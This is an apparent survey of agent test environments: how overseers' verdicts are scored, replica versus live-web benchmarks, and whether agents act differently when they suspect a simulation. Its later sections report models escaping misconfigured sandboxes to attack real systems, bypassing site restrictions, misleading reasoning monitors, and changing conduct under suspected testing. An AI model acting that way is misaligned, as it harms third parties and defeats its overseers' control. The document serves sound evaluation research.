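# Agent test environments in which the true outcome of each episode is known

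## What is recorded, who judges, and how judging is scored

A test environment for AI agents is a closed piece of software, such as a copy of an online shop or a simulated office, where researchers give an AI model tasks and record everything it changes. Most of these environments exist to measure how often agents succeed. A smaller body of research uses them to test whether reviewers, who may be people or other AI models, can tell what an agent did from less information than the researchers have. The researchers can check the reviewers' answers against the full record. Developers already use such reviews to compare agents, train them and decide whether an agent handled a case well, but in ordinary use nobody has a full record to check the reviews against.

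### The missing refund

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's support agent to refund an order. The agent looks up the order, reads the returns policy and replies "refund issued", but the shop's database has no record of a refund.

An *agent* here means an AI model that acts through tools over many steps. The one in this example can find orders, check eligibility and issue refunds. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from a freshly reset environment to the agent's last action. The *environment state* is everything stored in the test world at a given moment, such as orders, payments, settings and sent messages. The *trajectory* is the step-by-step record of the episode, including every tool call, tool result and message from the agent. The *true outcome* is what the agent actually achieved or changed. In this episode, the customer did not receive a refund.

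Different trajectories can end in the same state. A customer may be left without a refund because the agent never made the refund call, because the call returned an error, or because the call returned "success" and the payment system then dropped the request. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the distinction between trajectory and state with a flight booking. The agent may close with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

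A *success checker* is a program that decides, usually from the final state, whether the agent did the task. For the refund, the checker is a few lines of code that look for a refund record with the right order number and amount, but checkers for harder tasks make errors. The *overseer* is the person or model that judges the episode without knowing the true outcome. An overseer that is a language model is usually called a *judge*. The overseer's *view* is the evidence it gets.

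The part of an episode that a judge sees, called its view, limits which failures it can detect. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tests judges on a simulated refund desk, where the narrowest view contains only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. If two episodes have the same request and the same reply, "refund issued", but the database contains a refund in only one of them, a judge with this view is equally likely to accept either. A more capable model can't tell them apart either, because its input is the same for both.

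A long trajectory can leave the same gap. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that files, database records and screen contents may be missing from the text a judge receives, which is why some researchers now give judges tools to query the state themselves. *Transect* (2026) uses the broader term "observability envelope" for everything an evaluator can reliably see or infer. The envelope depends on the transcript, the analysis methods and the people who interpret the evidence, so two overseers who see the same evidence may still learn different amounts from it.

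Researchers reset the environment, run the agent, log every action, save the final state and establish the true outcome. They then show the overseer a chosen part of the record, called the view, and ask it to accept the episode as a success or reject it. Comparing these verdicts with the true outcomes over a few hundred episodes gives the overseer's error rates. Because the log is permanent, the researchers can present the same episodes again with a wider view, such as the reply plus the tool results, and measure how much the extra evidence helps. The overseer's instructions must stay the same for this comparison to work. Mohammadi's two main judges differed in both view and instructions, and separating the two effects took a further experiment that paired each view with each set of instructions.

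### Sandwiching

The idea of testing an overseer who knows less than the experimenter predates this work on agents. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) considered models that might outdo their human supervisors at tasks with no automatic score. Its main example was health advice from GPT-3, a language model that had learned from a great deal of medical text but had no particular tendency to give the best advice it could. Cotra proposed to "sandwich" a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at the task and one more capable, and to look for ways to help the weaker group reproduce the stronger group's judgments. For instance, people who cannot program would try to train a coding model to perform as well as it did when expert engineers trained it.

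Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned the proposal into a protocol and ran a first version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. "Scalable oversight" means supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. Under the protocol, the non-experts may use the model however they like but may take no help from the experts, including existing written material. The experts only grade the result at the end of each cycle. For the first experiment, the researchers simplified the protocol by limiting participants to chatting with the model, without retraining it, and by using the answer keys of existing tests in place of the experts.

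The tests were MMLU, a set of exam questions that often need specialist knowledge, and QuALITY, which asks about stories of some 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per QuALITY question, too little to read the story. With the assistant's help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. Five people worked on each test, but the researchers excluded one from each group who did far better unaided than the rest (84% against 57% on MMLU), because the design requires participants who lack the relevant knowledge. The experiment is good evidence that the method can be run, but with only four people per test and these exclusions, it is weak evidence of how much a chat assistant helps.

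In an agent environment, the logged state replaces the answer key. The overseer's handicap often changes too. Bowman's participants lacked specialist knowledge or time to read, whereas someone reading "refund issued" may understand refunds fully and lack only access to the database. *Sandwiching* in the original sense still appears in work related to agents. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people who ask a model to build software they could not specify or check alone. The study focuses on software requirements because reviewing a whole codebase takes expertise and makes it hard to tell coding errors from misunderstandings of what the user wanted.

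### Most oversight protocols have met only checkable questions

Researchers have proposed several procedures to help a weak overseer. The best known is debate, in which AI models argue for and against an answer before a judge. Researchers still test it mainly on questions with an answer key. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used programming-contest problems and abstract grid puzzles. Adding a critic improved the weaker judge's verdicts for three of five pairings of models and made no measurable difference for the other two. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics with a weaker model as judge. With a critic, the judge's verdicts agreed with the true answers for longer, and the trained model's peak accuracy was 74.7%, against 72.6% without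 one. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also used expert-level question sets to test a rival protocol, in which the models cooperate to resolve their disagreement.

Elasky and Kenton both picked tasks with verifiable answers so that they could audit the judge, and both leave open-ended work to later studies. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls the evidence for debate primarily theoretical, which understates what those two experiments contribute, but it correctly notes that open-ended agent work often has no verifiable answer for each step. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) doubts that the protocols would carry over to loosely defined research tasks at all. When such a task is split up, the parts still require judgment, and existing protocols have no way to recombine uncertain answers whose errors are correlated.

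### Three sources of the known answer

An experimenter can compute the outcome from the state, plant it in advance, or ask people to assign it.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) computes the outcome of each episode with a program. The benchmark simulates retail and airline help desks, with a second language model playing the customer and a database that the agent can reach only through its tools. For every task, annotators write down the database changes that a correct agent would make. An agent passes only if the final database matches the expected one exactly and its replies contain certain required facts, such as the amount of a refund. This works only if each task has a single correct end state, so the researchers rewrote the customers' instructions to remove ambiguity, running each retail task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 Turbo agent and inspecting those with low success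 rates. They still caution that a pass may be necessary but is not sufficient for a successful episode. For example, an agent that issues a return without first getting the customer's confirmation breaks the shop's policy, but the final database still matches the expected one.

Mohammadi creates episodes with known outcomes by injecting faults. A fixed script handles each support case correctly, and a second program changes one step (for example, it skips the eligibility check or refunds the wrong amount) and replays the episode so that all later tool results are genuine. This produced 100 clean episodes and 300 faulty ones, all labeled exactly without an annotator. *AgentHorizon* (2026) gets a similar effect by pairing instructions that differ in one subtle requirement, which determines whether a recorded workflow counts as a success. The drawback of injecting faults is that the experimenter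 chooses the mistakes, and Mohammadi acknowledges that the mix is unlike the mistakes an agent makes on its own.

People must judge the outcome when a database can't determine it, as with errands on live websites. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, asked annotators whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. On one set of 106 episodes, each labeled by at least two annotators, the annotators agreed with one another at a Cohen's kappa of only 0.53–0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The automated judge under test agreed with their combined labels at 0.58. Labels this noisy can show that a judge does about as well as a person, but not that it does better. When the annotators then saw the judge's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly all from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues interpret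 these changes as failures the annotators had missed at first. Some may equally be deference to a confident explanation, and the labels alone cannot distinguish the two.

Some studies combine automated tests with human review. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) planted five behaviour changes in each of a set of software projects. Each change had to pass the project's existing tests and fail a new test written to expose it. Human reviewers then checked the written explanation of every change and reached final agreement on 468 of 500.

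### Scoring the overseer

Suppose the support agent runs through 200 episodes and the log establishes that 120 succeeded. The overseer, who has read only the replies and the tool results, gives these verdicts:

| True outcome | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 110 | 10 | 120 |
| Failure | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 134 | 66 | 200 |

*Accuracy* is the share of correct verdicts, (110 + 56) / 200, or 83%. The *false positive rate* is the share of failed episodes that the overseer accepted, 24 / 80, or 30%. The *false negative rate* is the share of successful episodes that the overseer rejected, 10 / 120, or about 8%. Some authors swap the labels. Mohammadi counts a flagged fault as the positive, so a false positive in that study is a false negative here.

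An overseer who accepted everything would have an accuracy of 60% on these episodes without reading a word. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement of that sort:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.83, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each verdict and each outcome occurs. The overseer accepted 67% of the episodes and 60% succeeded, so $p_e$ = 0.67 × 0.60 + 0.33 × 0.40 = 0.534. Kappa is then 0.296 / 0.466, or about 0.635. Kappa is zero for the overseer who accepts everything.

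Judges with nearly the same kappa can make opposite kinds of errors. On Rosset and colleagues' other set of 140 episodes, their judge had an accuracy of 0.81 and a kappa of 0.64, almost the same as the imaginary overseer's, with a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 32%. It would catch almost all of the missing refunds but reject about a third of the good work, whereas the imaginary overseer accepts nearly a third of the missing refunds. Elasky and colleagues argue that if the verdicts serve as rewards in training, false positives do more damage because they teach the model that flawed work is acceptable, while false negatives only withhold credit.

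Accuracy and kappa also depend on the mix of successes and failures. If the failures rise from 80 to 360 while the 120 successes and the overseer's two error rates stay the same, the overseer accepts 110 successes and 108 failures, so almost half of the accepted episodes are failures. Accuracy drops to 75% and kappa to 0.48. This is one reason why studies report measures that account for both classes. *AgentHorizon* uses balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of successes and failures judged correctly (81% in the original example). Elasky and colleagues average a score for each class, and Kenton and colleagues use a correlation between verdicts and outcomes.

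Some overseers return a score instead of a yes or no. The usual measure for these is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on the cut-off for accepting.

All of these figures are uncertain because the samples are small. With 80 failures, an observed false positive rate of 30% is compatible with a true rate of about 21% to 41%. Mohammadi's best judge raised no false alarms on 100 clean episodes, but its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. If only one episode in twenty were faulty, a judge with a 3.6% false alarm rate would be wrong in 45% of the episodes it flagged.

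## Copies of websites and applications versus the live internet

A program can compute the true outcome of an episode only if the researchers can read whatever the agent changed. In τ-bench they can, because the shop is a small database on their own machine. If the agent handled a refund on a real shop's website, the record would be in the shop's database, and the researchers could see only what a customer sees.

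τ-bench's two help desks are *replicas*, meaning self-hosted copies or imitations of websites and applications. So are WebArena (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a group of working websites that includes a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service, and AppWorld (Trivedi, Khot and colleagues, 2024), which imitates nine everyday apps for payments, music, email and so on. Other test worlds run real applications inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the researchers can save and restore like a file. OSWorld (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this with desktop programs, and AndroidWorld (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) does it with apps on an emulated phone. WebVoyager (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) and Online-Mind2Web (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) copy nothing and send the agent to live websites.

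| Test world | What the experimenter can read afterwards | What a reset restores | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replica (WebArena, τ-bench, AppWorld) | Every stored record, including those the agent changed by accident | Everything | Much of the real site's size and clutter, and its other users |
| Real applications in a virtual machine or emulator (OSWorld, AndroidWorld) | Files, settings and the applications' local databases | The whole machine, but no online account or website that it uses | Most remote services and the people on them |
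| Live web (WebVoyager, Online-Mind2Web) | Screenshots, the pages sent to the browser, the agent's actions and its final answer | The browser | The server's database and a repeatable starting point |

### Worlds the researchers control

The shop, forum and code-hosting service in WebArena run on open-source software that real organizations also use. The researchers filled these sites with content sampled from real websites, including about 90,000 products. After an episode, the experimenter can query a site directly to check whether the agent posted the comment or changed the price.

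In AppWorld, the agent acts by writing code instead of using screens. Its code can call any of the apps' 457 functions, such as one that sends a payment, in a world of about 100 fictional people with accounts, friends and purchase histories. The apps store all their data in databases, which the experimenter can copy before and after the episode. Comparing the copies shows whether the agent paid the right friend and whether it paid anyone else.

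In OSWorld the agent works through the ordinary screens of programs such as LibreOffice and Thunderbird, so it deals with the real menus and dialog boxes. But the environment state is scattered across the machine in many formats. A τ-bench episode can be checked with one database comparison, whereas OSWorld needs code that can open a spreadsheet for one task and read a browser setting for another. Checking is easier in AndroidWorld, because many phone apps keep their data in a small local database that the experimenter can read and write. The experimenter can therefore fill in the details of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks at random, with a new contact name or date each time, and still know the right answer.

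A virtual machine lets researchers control only what is stored inside it. Some of OSWorld's browser tasks open live websites, which can change between runs. Eight of its 369 tasks use a Google Drive account, whose contents are kept on Google's servers, and the maintainers allow teams to leave those tasks out.

### What live sites do to a test

*Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the problems with live sites. It audits WebVoyager, a benchmark that gives agents 643 tasks on 15 real websites, including Amazon, GitHub and Google Flights. Two annotators independently checked every task for a clear goal and a clear standard of success, and the researchers compared how earlier studies had run the benchmark. They found 11 kinds of shortcoming, some in the wording of the tasks and others in the conditions under which people ran them.

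Many tasks become impossible as time passes. More than 75 of them contain fixed dates, such as a hotel stay in January 2024, and no agent can complete them after those dates. Teams then choose new dates, often without saying how. The choice affects difficulty, because an agent clicking through a calendar month by month has more work if the stay is further away. Other tasks depend on the time of day, such as finding a locksmith who is "open now".

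What an agent sees on a live website also depends on its location. ESPN's home page shows or hides whole sports depending on the visitor's country, Amazon changes its language, and European rules lead sites to show cookie banners that an agent must dismiss. One earlier team tested its agent, Agent-E, from India, but most others did not report where they ran their tests.

Some sites, including Amazon and Cambridge Dictionary, intermittently show CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from programs) or refuse access to visitors that behave like software. The Agent-E team counted CAPTCHAs as failed tasks, while many other teams did not report how they handled them. An agent's score can therefore drop because a website improved its defences.

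The need for accounts and payments limits which tasks a live test can include. One WebVoyager task told the agent to "book" a hotel near the Louvre, which would literally require logging in and paying. The task was meant only to test whether the agent could find a suitable hotel, so Akkil and colleagues changed the verb to "find". Live benchmarks rely heavily on lookup tasks because few researchers want to pay for hundreds of bookings or cancel them. These benchmarks therefore provide little evidence about whether an agent completes a refund or whether an overseer can tell if it did.

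Teams responded to broken tasks by editing the test. The developers of Browser Use, another web agent, removed 55 tasks as impossible, though Akkil and colleagues judged many of these merely difficult. Skyvern's developers replaced a search for a five-star cookie recipe with a search for one rated at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier to find. OpenAI removed an unstated number of tasks before reporting a success rate of 87% for its browser agent Operator. The Agent-E team's 73.2% covered all 643 tasks, so the two figures can't be used to rank the agents.

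Browser Use's grading added another bias because people reviewed only the episodes that an automatic grader had marked as failures or left undecided. Suppose an agent succeeds in 70 of 100 episodes and the grader misjudges one in five successes and one in five failures. It accepts 56 of the successes and 6 of the failures, for a reported rate of 62%. Reviewing the 38 rejected episodes recovers the 14 missed successes but leaves the 6 false ones in place, so the reported rate rises to 76%. Xue and colleagues found that automatic graders disagreed with human annotators on 20–40% of WebVoyager episodes, so the assumed error rate is not extreme.

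### The repaired benchmark and Operator's score

Akkil and colleagues built a replacement with 535 tasks, 35 for each website and 45 for search engines. Every task names the site the agent must use, so an agent stuck on one site can't fall back on a search engine. A script fills in dates relative to the day of the test, such as a stay that begins 20 days later. A person may step in to solve a CAPTCHA, and the agent may retry after an outage or a block, but not after its own mistake. The researchers removed the tasks that a model could answer from memory, such as the world record for the 100 meters, which made up about 15% of the original set.

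Each Operator episode was recorded on video, and two people reviewed each task against written criteria for success. Operator succeeded on 68.6% of tasks, ranging from 100% on Apple's website to 35% on Booking.com.

The drop from 87% to 68.6% is too large to be sampling error, since 535 tasks give a range of roughly 65% to 72%. The cause is less clear, because the new benchmark is harder by design, forbids switching sites and counts every task, and any of these would lower the score. Running Operator on the original tasks under the new rules would have separated the effect of the rules from that of the tasks. Most of the audit's authors work at Emergence AI, which builds web agents, including Agent-E. Operator dates from early 2025, so the result is better evidence of how much a live score can change with the test than of what agents can do now. The scores for single websites are also imprecise.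 With 35 tasks, an observed 35% is compatible with a true rate from about 21% to 52%.

The reviewers agreed on 95.9% of their judgments. If that figure refers to the Operator episodes, and each reviewer accepted about 69% of them, Cohen's kappa would be roughly 0.9, well above the agreement among annotators in Rosset and colleagues' study. Written criteria for each task probably explain part of the difference. But both reviewers would wrongly accept an episode in which the site confirmed a request and then dropped it, and on a live site the researchers have no database that would show the mistake.

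Researchers cannot restore the final state of a live site later to give a judge more to inspect, as they can with a replica. A judge who returns to the site to check a price will see the current price, which may differ from the one the agent saw.

### What replicas leave out

Akkil and colleagues argue that simulated sites offer a narrower range of page designs and interactions than real sites, which are full of elaborate date pickers, pop-ups, endlessly scrolling lists and content embedded from elsewhere. Stored copies of real pages look right, but the agent can visit only what someone saved. An agent that does well on simulated or stored sites may do worse on the live internet, and researchers would not find this out by testing it on the copies.

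Copies also differ from live sites in size. τ-bench's retail database has 50 products and 1,000 orders, so an agent that looks for the wrong item will find few plausible matches. WebArena's shop is far larger but lacks the advertising and constant changes of a commercial site. Some researchers now use models to convert live sites into replicas, which makes detail easier to copy.

Other users are harder to copy. In most replicas, nobody buys the last item while the agent is comparing prices, edits the document the agent has open, or replies to its email a day later. Because only the agent changes the database, the true outcome is easy to compute by comparing the first and last states. An overseer's work is also easier than in a busy office, where the overseer would first have to work out which changes the agent made.

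Fixed sets of tasks also become outdated. Kovuru and Jannu (2026) point out in *CoArena* that published tasks leak into the data used to train later models, and that people's requests change with the software they use. In their alternative, users submit their own tasks, and two agents attempt each one at the same time in separate, new virtual desktops with access to the public internet. The system records a screenshot and an action for every step. A person then picks the better result without knowing which agent produced it.

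Running the agents side by side is a good way to handle changing websites, since a price change or an outage is likely to affect both. But it doesn't supply a known outcome, because a person can prefer one of two refund episodes without establishing that either customer got the money. Kovuru and Jannu work for the company that makes CoArena, and all the numbers in their paper are illustrative or simulated, so it is too early to say how well the method works.

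### Isolation is part of the design

Actions in a replica have no real consequences, which is a limitation but also one of the main reasons to use one. This is true only if the replica is actually closed, and during 2026 Anthropic found that several of its cybersecurity tests were not.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An outside partner built the environments. The prompts told Anthropic's Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, attributed this to a misunderstanding between the company and its partner. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September,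 added a fourth incident. The four incidents involved four models and seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

In the case that most concerned the company, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then gained access to a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. In a third, an internal research model broke into unrelated accounts and stopped once it concluded that they were real. In the fourth, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

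Several ordinary design choices contributed. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. Nobody had tested every route to the internet before the runs began, and nobody was watching the logs in real time. An active website used the invented company's name. Designers can avoid such collisions by using address endings that internet standards reserve for this purpose, such as ".test".

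An open internet connection also makes the record of an episode incomplete. A replica's log is complete because the agent can change only what is inside the replica. Once these agents reached outside systems, third parties held part of the environment state. Anthropic had to reconstruct what happened from transcripts, and the two organizations it could initially reach had not noticed anything. A first search of about 141,000 runs found three incidents but missed the fourth because it overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of a connection, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as severe.

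Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had written in their reasoning that the targets were simulated. By September it considered that reasoning biased and thought it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points midway through the episode with edited evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. As the company says, better isolation would have prevented the damage, but the models' conduct was a separate problem.

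The same reasoning misled an automated monitor. When Anthropic ran its new monitors over the old transcripts, those that read the models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they relied on the model's account that no real system was at stake. They caught the other incidents, and separate monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior. An agent's reasoning can therefore mislead a reviewer as well as provide evidence, whereas a log of outside connections would have shown whether the agent had reached a real system.

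To study the behavior safely, the researchers simulated the Mythos 5 scenario and again ran into the limits of replicas. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about what these rates imply for real systems, and whether agents act differently when they suspect a simulation is a separate research question.

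Closing a misconfigured connection doesn't help when a test is supposed to have internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 live access and the model took a series of unauthorized actions. A closed environment may not stay closed either. OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of one through a previously unknown software flaw.

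In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases from ordinary tests and everyday work. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

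Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that the suspension applies to all of them and will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents. Until then, its internal browsing tests have to run on replicas or stored pages, which lack the changing content and bot defences of real sites.

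## Whether agents act differently when the environment looks simulated

Running browsing tests on replica sites protects outsiders, but an agent that notices a site is a copy may not behave as it would on a real one. The episode is then poor evidence about deployment, even if the log is complete and the outcome is certain. Suppose the support agent from the refund example suspects it is being tested and double-checks the payment record, which it would not do in deployment. The test set would contain too few false reports of a refund, and researchers would be measuring their overseer on an unrealistic mix of failures.

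An agent may recognize that someone is testing it (*evaluation awareness*) or that the websites, people or tool results around it are not real (*simulation awareness*). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, expect the two to bias a test in opposite directions. An agent that thinks its targets are fictional may do things it would not do to real people, so the test overstates the danger. The test understates the danger if the agent behaves better than usual, as it may when it realizes the test is about its conduct.

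### Suspicion from the task and from the environment

An agent may suspect a test because of its task or because of how its environment responds. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) separated these two causes while testing whether four models would sabotage safety research at an AI company. The study used Petri, an open-source tool in which a second model, the auditor, plays the user and writes the result of every tool call, so none of the agent's commands runs. Unlike a replica, this kind of environment has no database behind it, so the auditor can contradict itself, and each contradiction may lead the agent to suspect a test.

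The researchers collected real sessions in which UK AI Security Institute staff used the coding agent Claude Code. A model summarized each session as a task, and the researchers ran these everyday tasks through Petri with a system prompt, tools and context handling modeled on Claude Code's. Each re-creation has the same task as the real session, so any difference between them should come from the environment. The researchers then ran their sabotage scenarios through the same scaffolding, changing the task but keeping the environment.

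The researchers showed pairs of transcripts to the three Claude models, but not to GPT-5, and asked which transcript in each pair was more likely to come from an evaluation. On the everyday tasks, the best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. On the sabotage scenarios, the models could tell the difference, and their explanations often mentioned the high stakes. Souly and colleagues think some suspicion is unavoidable because the riskiest tasks are ones that people probably don't yet give to models. They also argue that suspicion does less harm when test tasks match real ones, since a task that looks suspicious in a test would look just as suspicious in real use.

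A refund request by itself should raise little suspicion, but a planted conflict may raise more. In *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), agents often mentioned a test while staffing a project in a simulated office chat, where two employees had private reasons to avoid the same colleague.

The 62% result has two weaknesses. All the real sessions came from one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each model under test produced its own re-creations, so differences in style may have affected the comparison. The models tested also date from late 2025. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, re-created 50 real Claude Code tasks for newer models and measured a *realism win rate*, the share of pairs in which a model ranks the simulated transcript as more realistic than the real one. A rate of 50% would mean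 the model can't tell them apart. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the best single method stayed below 20%.

### Cues that give a simulation away

*Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (Habdank, 2026) describes an agent that runs life support for four people in a simulated lunar habitat. The agent works in four-hour shifts while an attacker sends messages over the radio link to try to persuade it to switch the equipment off. In early runs, agents inferred that the habitat was simulated. The paper lists the cues they picked up and describes how the researcher removed them.

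| Cue | Correction |
|---|---|
| Equipment readings of zero on the first shift | The plant runs for 24 simulated hours before the agent takes over |
| Timestamps that count from zero | Calendar dates |
| Placeholder names for the crew | Names of living astronauts |
| Two readings in one shift with the same timestamp | Every tool call moves the clock forward slightly |
| Sensor names typical of BioSim, the underlying simulator | Realistic equipment names |
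| Readable files that labeled the attack as test material | A restricted workspace |

After these corrections, the agents almost stopped mentioning a simulation in their shift reports. Words such as "simulated" appeared in three reports across 672 episodes, and the agent did not claim to be in a simulation in any of them. Such words were more common in the written reasoning that some of the models also return, so the reports alone would have made the corrections look complete. Before any attack message arrived, Grok 4.7 used them in its reasoning in 54 of 72 episodes, nearly always on its first shift, compared with 11 of 140 for its predecessor, Grok 4.6.

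An impossible task is another cue that the environment is simulated. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), which reproduced an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, gave agents a job that depended on a broken connection. Many agents concluded that they were being tested on whether they would make up data. One model, GLM 5.2, decided it was in a constructed test of its abilities and began trying routes outside its instructions. A broken button in a replica could have the same effect, so designers have reason to check that every task is solvable, even when they only care about conduct.

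In early versions of *SayDo* (Alt, 2026), a set of robot tasks with hidden hazards, models often suspected a test when the hazard came first. Alt therefore put one or two harmless jobs from the same shift before each hazardous one.

Agents also see signs of simulation that aren't there. The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking exercises, again with a model inventing the tool results. The agent correctly spotted a bug in a simulated CAPTCHA. It also dismissed a file fingerprint as synthetic for having 63 characters, but *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports a count of 64. Better simulation can remove bugs like the one in the CAPTCHA, but it can't stop an agent from miscounting.

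### Making simulations more convincing

To make tests look less simulated, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) uses a classifier that checks each of the auditor's actions and requests a rewrite if the action looks implausible. The developers also rewrote the scenarios by hand, adding names, places and background so that the auditor had less to invent. On Claude models, the median drop in stated awareness was 37.2% with the classifier, 21.7% with the new scenarios and 47.3% with both. The changes also made opportunities to misbehave appear later and among mundane material, and some models missed them. Researchers who plant such opportunities need to log whether the agent saw them, so that they don't mistake a missed opportunity for a resisted one.

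In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026), giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases raised the average realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% in tests for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended work). The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly, so the less realistic tests had apparently not distorted the result much in that setting.

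Ahlqvist and colleagues used more computation on each simulated reply. The auditor drafts four candidates and revises each twice. A copy of the model under test criticizes the drafts and picks the one that looks most like real use. Sonnet 4.6's win rate rose from 10% to 26%. The gains were smaller for Gemini 3.5 Flash (14% to 23%), Opus 4.8 (2% to 7%) and GPT-5.5 (1% to 6%). On a smaller set of scenarios, the revised replies reached 28% for Sonnet 4.6. Using a similar amount of computation on a longer audit with many branches, and keeping the most realistic branch, reached only 18% on the same set.

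All these rates are far below 50%, and the gain may come partly from the setup, because the same model picks the replies and judges the finished transcripts. Making the audits more realistic also made them stray from their purpose. GPT-5.5's critiques mentioned the test's goal only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8, and its audits strayed furthest from their instructions. A second method ran the agent inside the real Claude Code program or its equivalents from other companies, while the auditor still supplied the user's messages and tool results. This raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate on coding tasks from 9% to 21% but did not reduce how often models mentioned a test.

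Replaying real conversations avoids the need to invent most of the test environment. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues cut off de-identified ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). According to Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils Deployment Simulation to predict AI risks ahead of GPT-5.6 launch*, GPT-5.2 recognized that it was being tested 99.72% of the time in OpenAI's traditional evaluations and 5.12% of the time in replayed conversations. It also mistook real traffic for a test 5.38% of the time.

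When the rate of a misbehavior changed by at least half after release, the replays also correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The largest error was for a form of reward hacking that was 21 times as common as forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute this error mainly to differences between the replay setup and the real product.

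Replay is hardest for agents because their next step depends on files, databases and websites as they were during the original session. Unless someone saved that state, a model has to invent the tool results, and the true outcome can't be computed from a database.

### Whether suspicion changes conduct

Alt's *SayDo* tests six models on eleven tasks in which a harmless instruction leads to harm because of something in the scene. For example, a beaker for liquid waste already holds acid and one of the leftovers is bleach. The tasks take forms ranging from a chat question to control of a simulated robot arm. Where the reasoning was visible, it suggested that the model suspected a test in 19% of the episodes that required a single answer and 6% of those in which the model acted step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the source of most of these cases, carried out the harmful action in 24% of the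 episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. The other two open-weight models also tended to carry out the harmful action less often when they suspected a test.

Part of that gap may come from the mix of episodes, because suspicion was more common in the single-answer tasks, where the models behaved more safely anyway. Suspicion could also lead to unsafe behavior. In one episode, DeepSeek reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation, guessed that it was supposed to mix the chemicals, and poured them.

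In the lunar habitat, recognizing a simulation made no visible difference. Grok 4.7 mentioned a simulation in five of six episodes under both system prompts, but it cut life support in all six when the prompt described the attacker's channel as the agent's own orders, and in none when the prompt described it as messages from a peer. Six episodes per condition is a small sample, but the description of the channel mattered more than the suspicion of a simulation.

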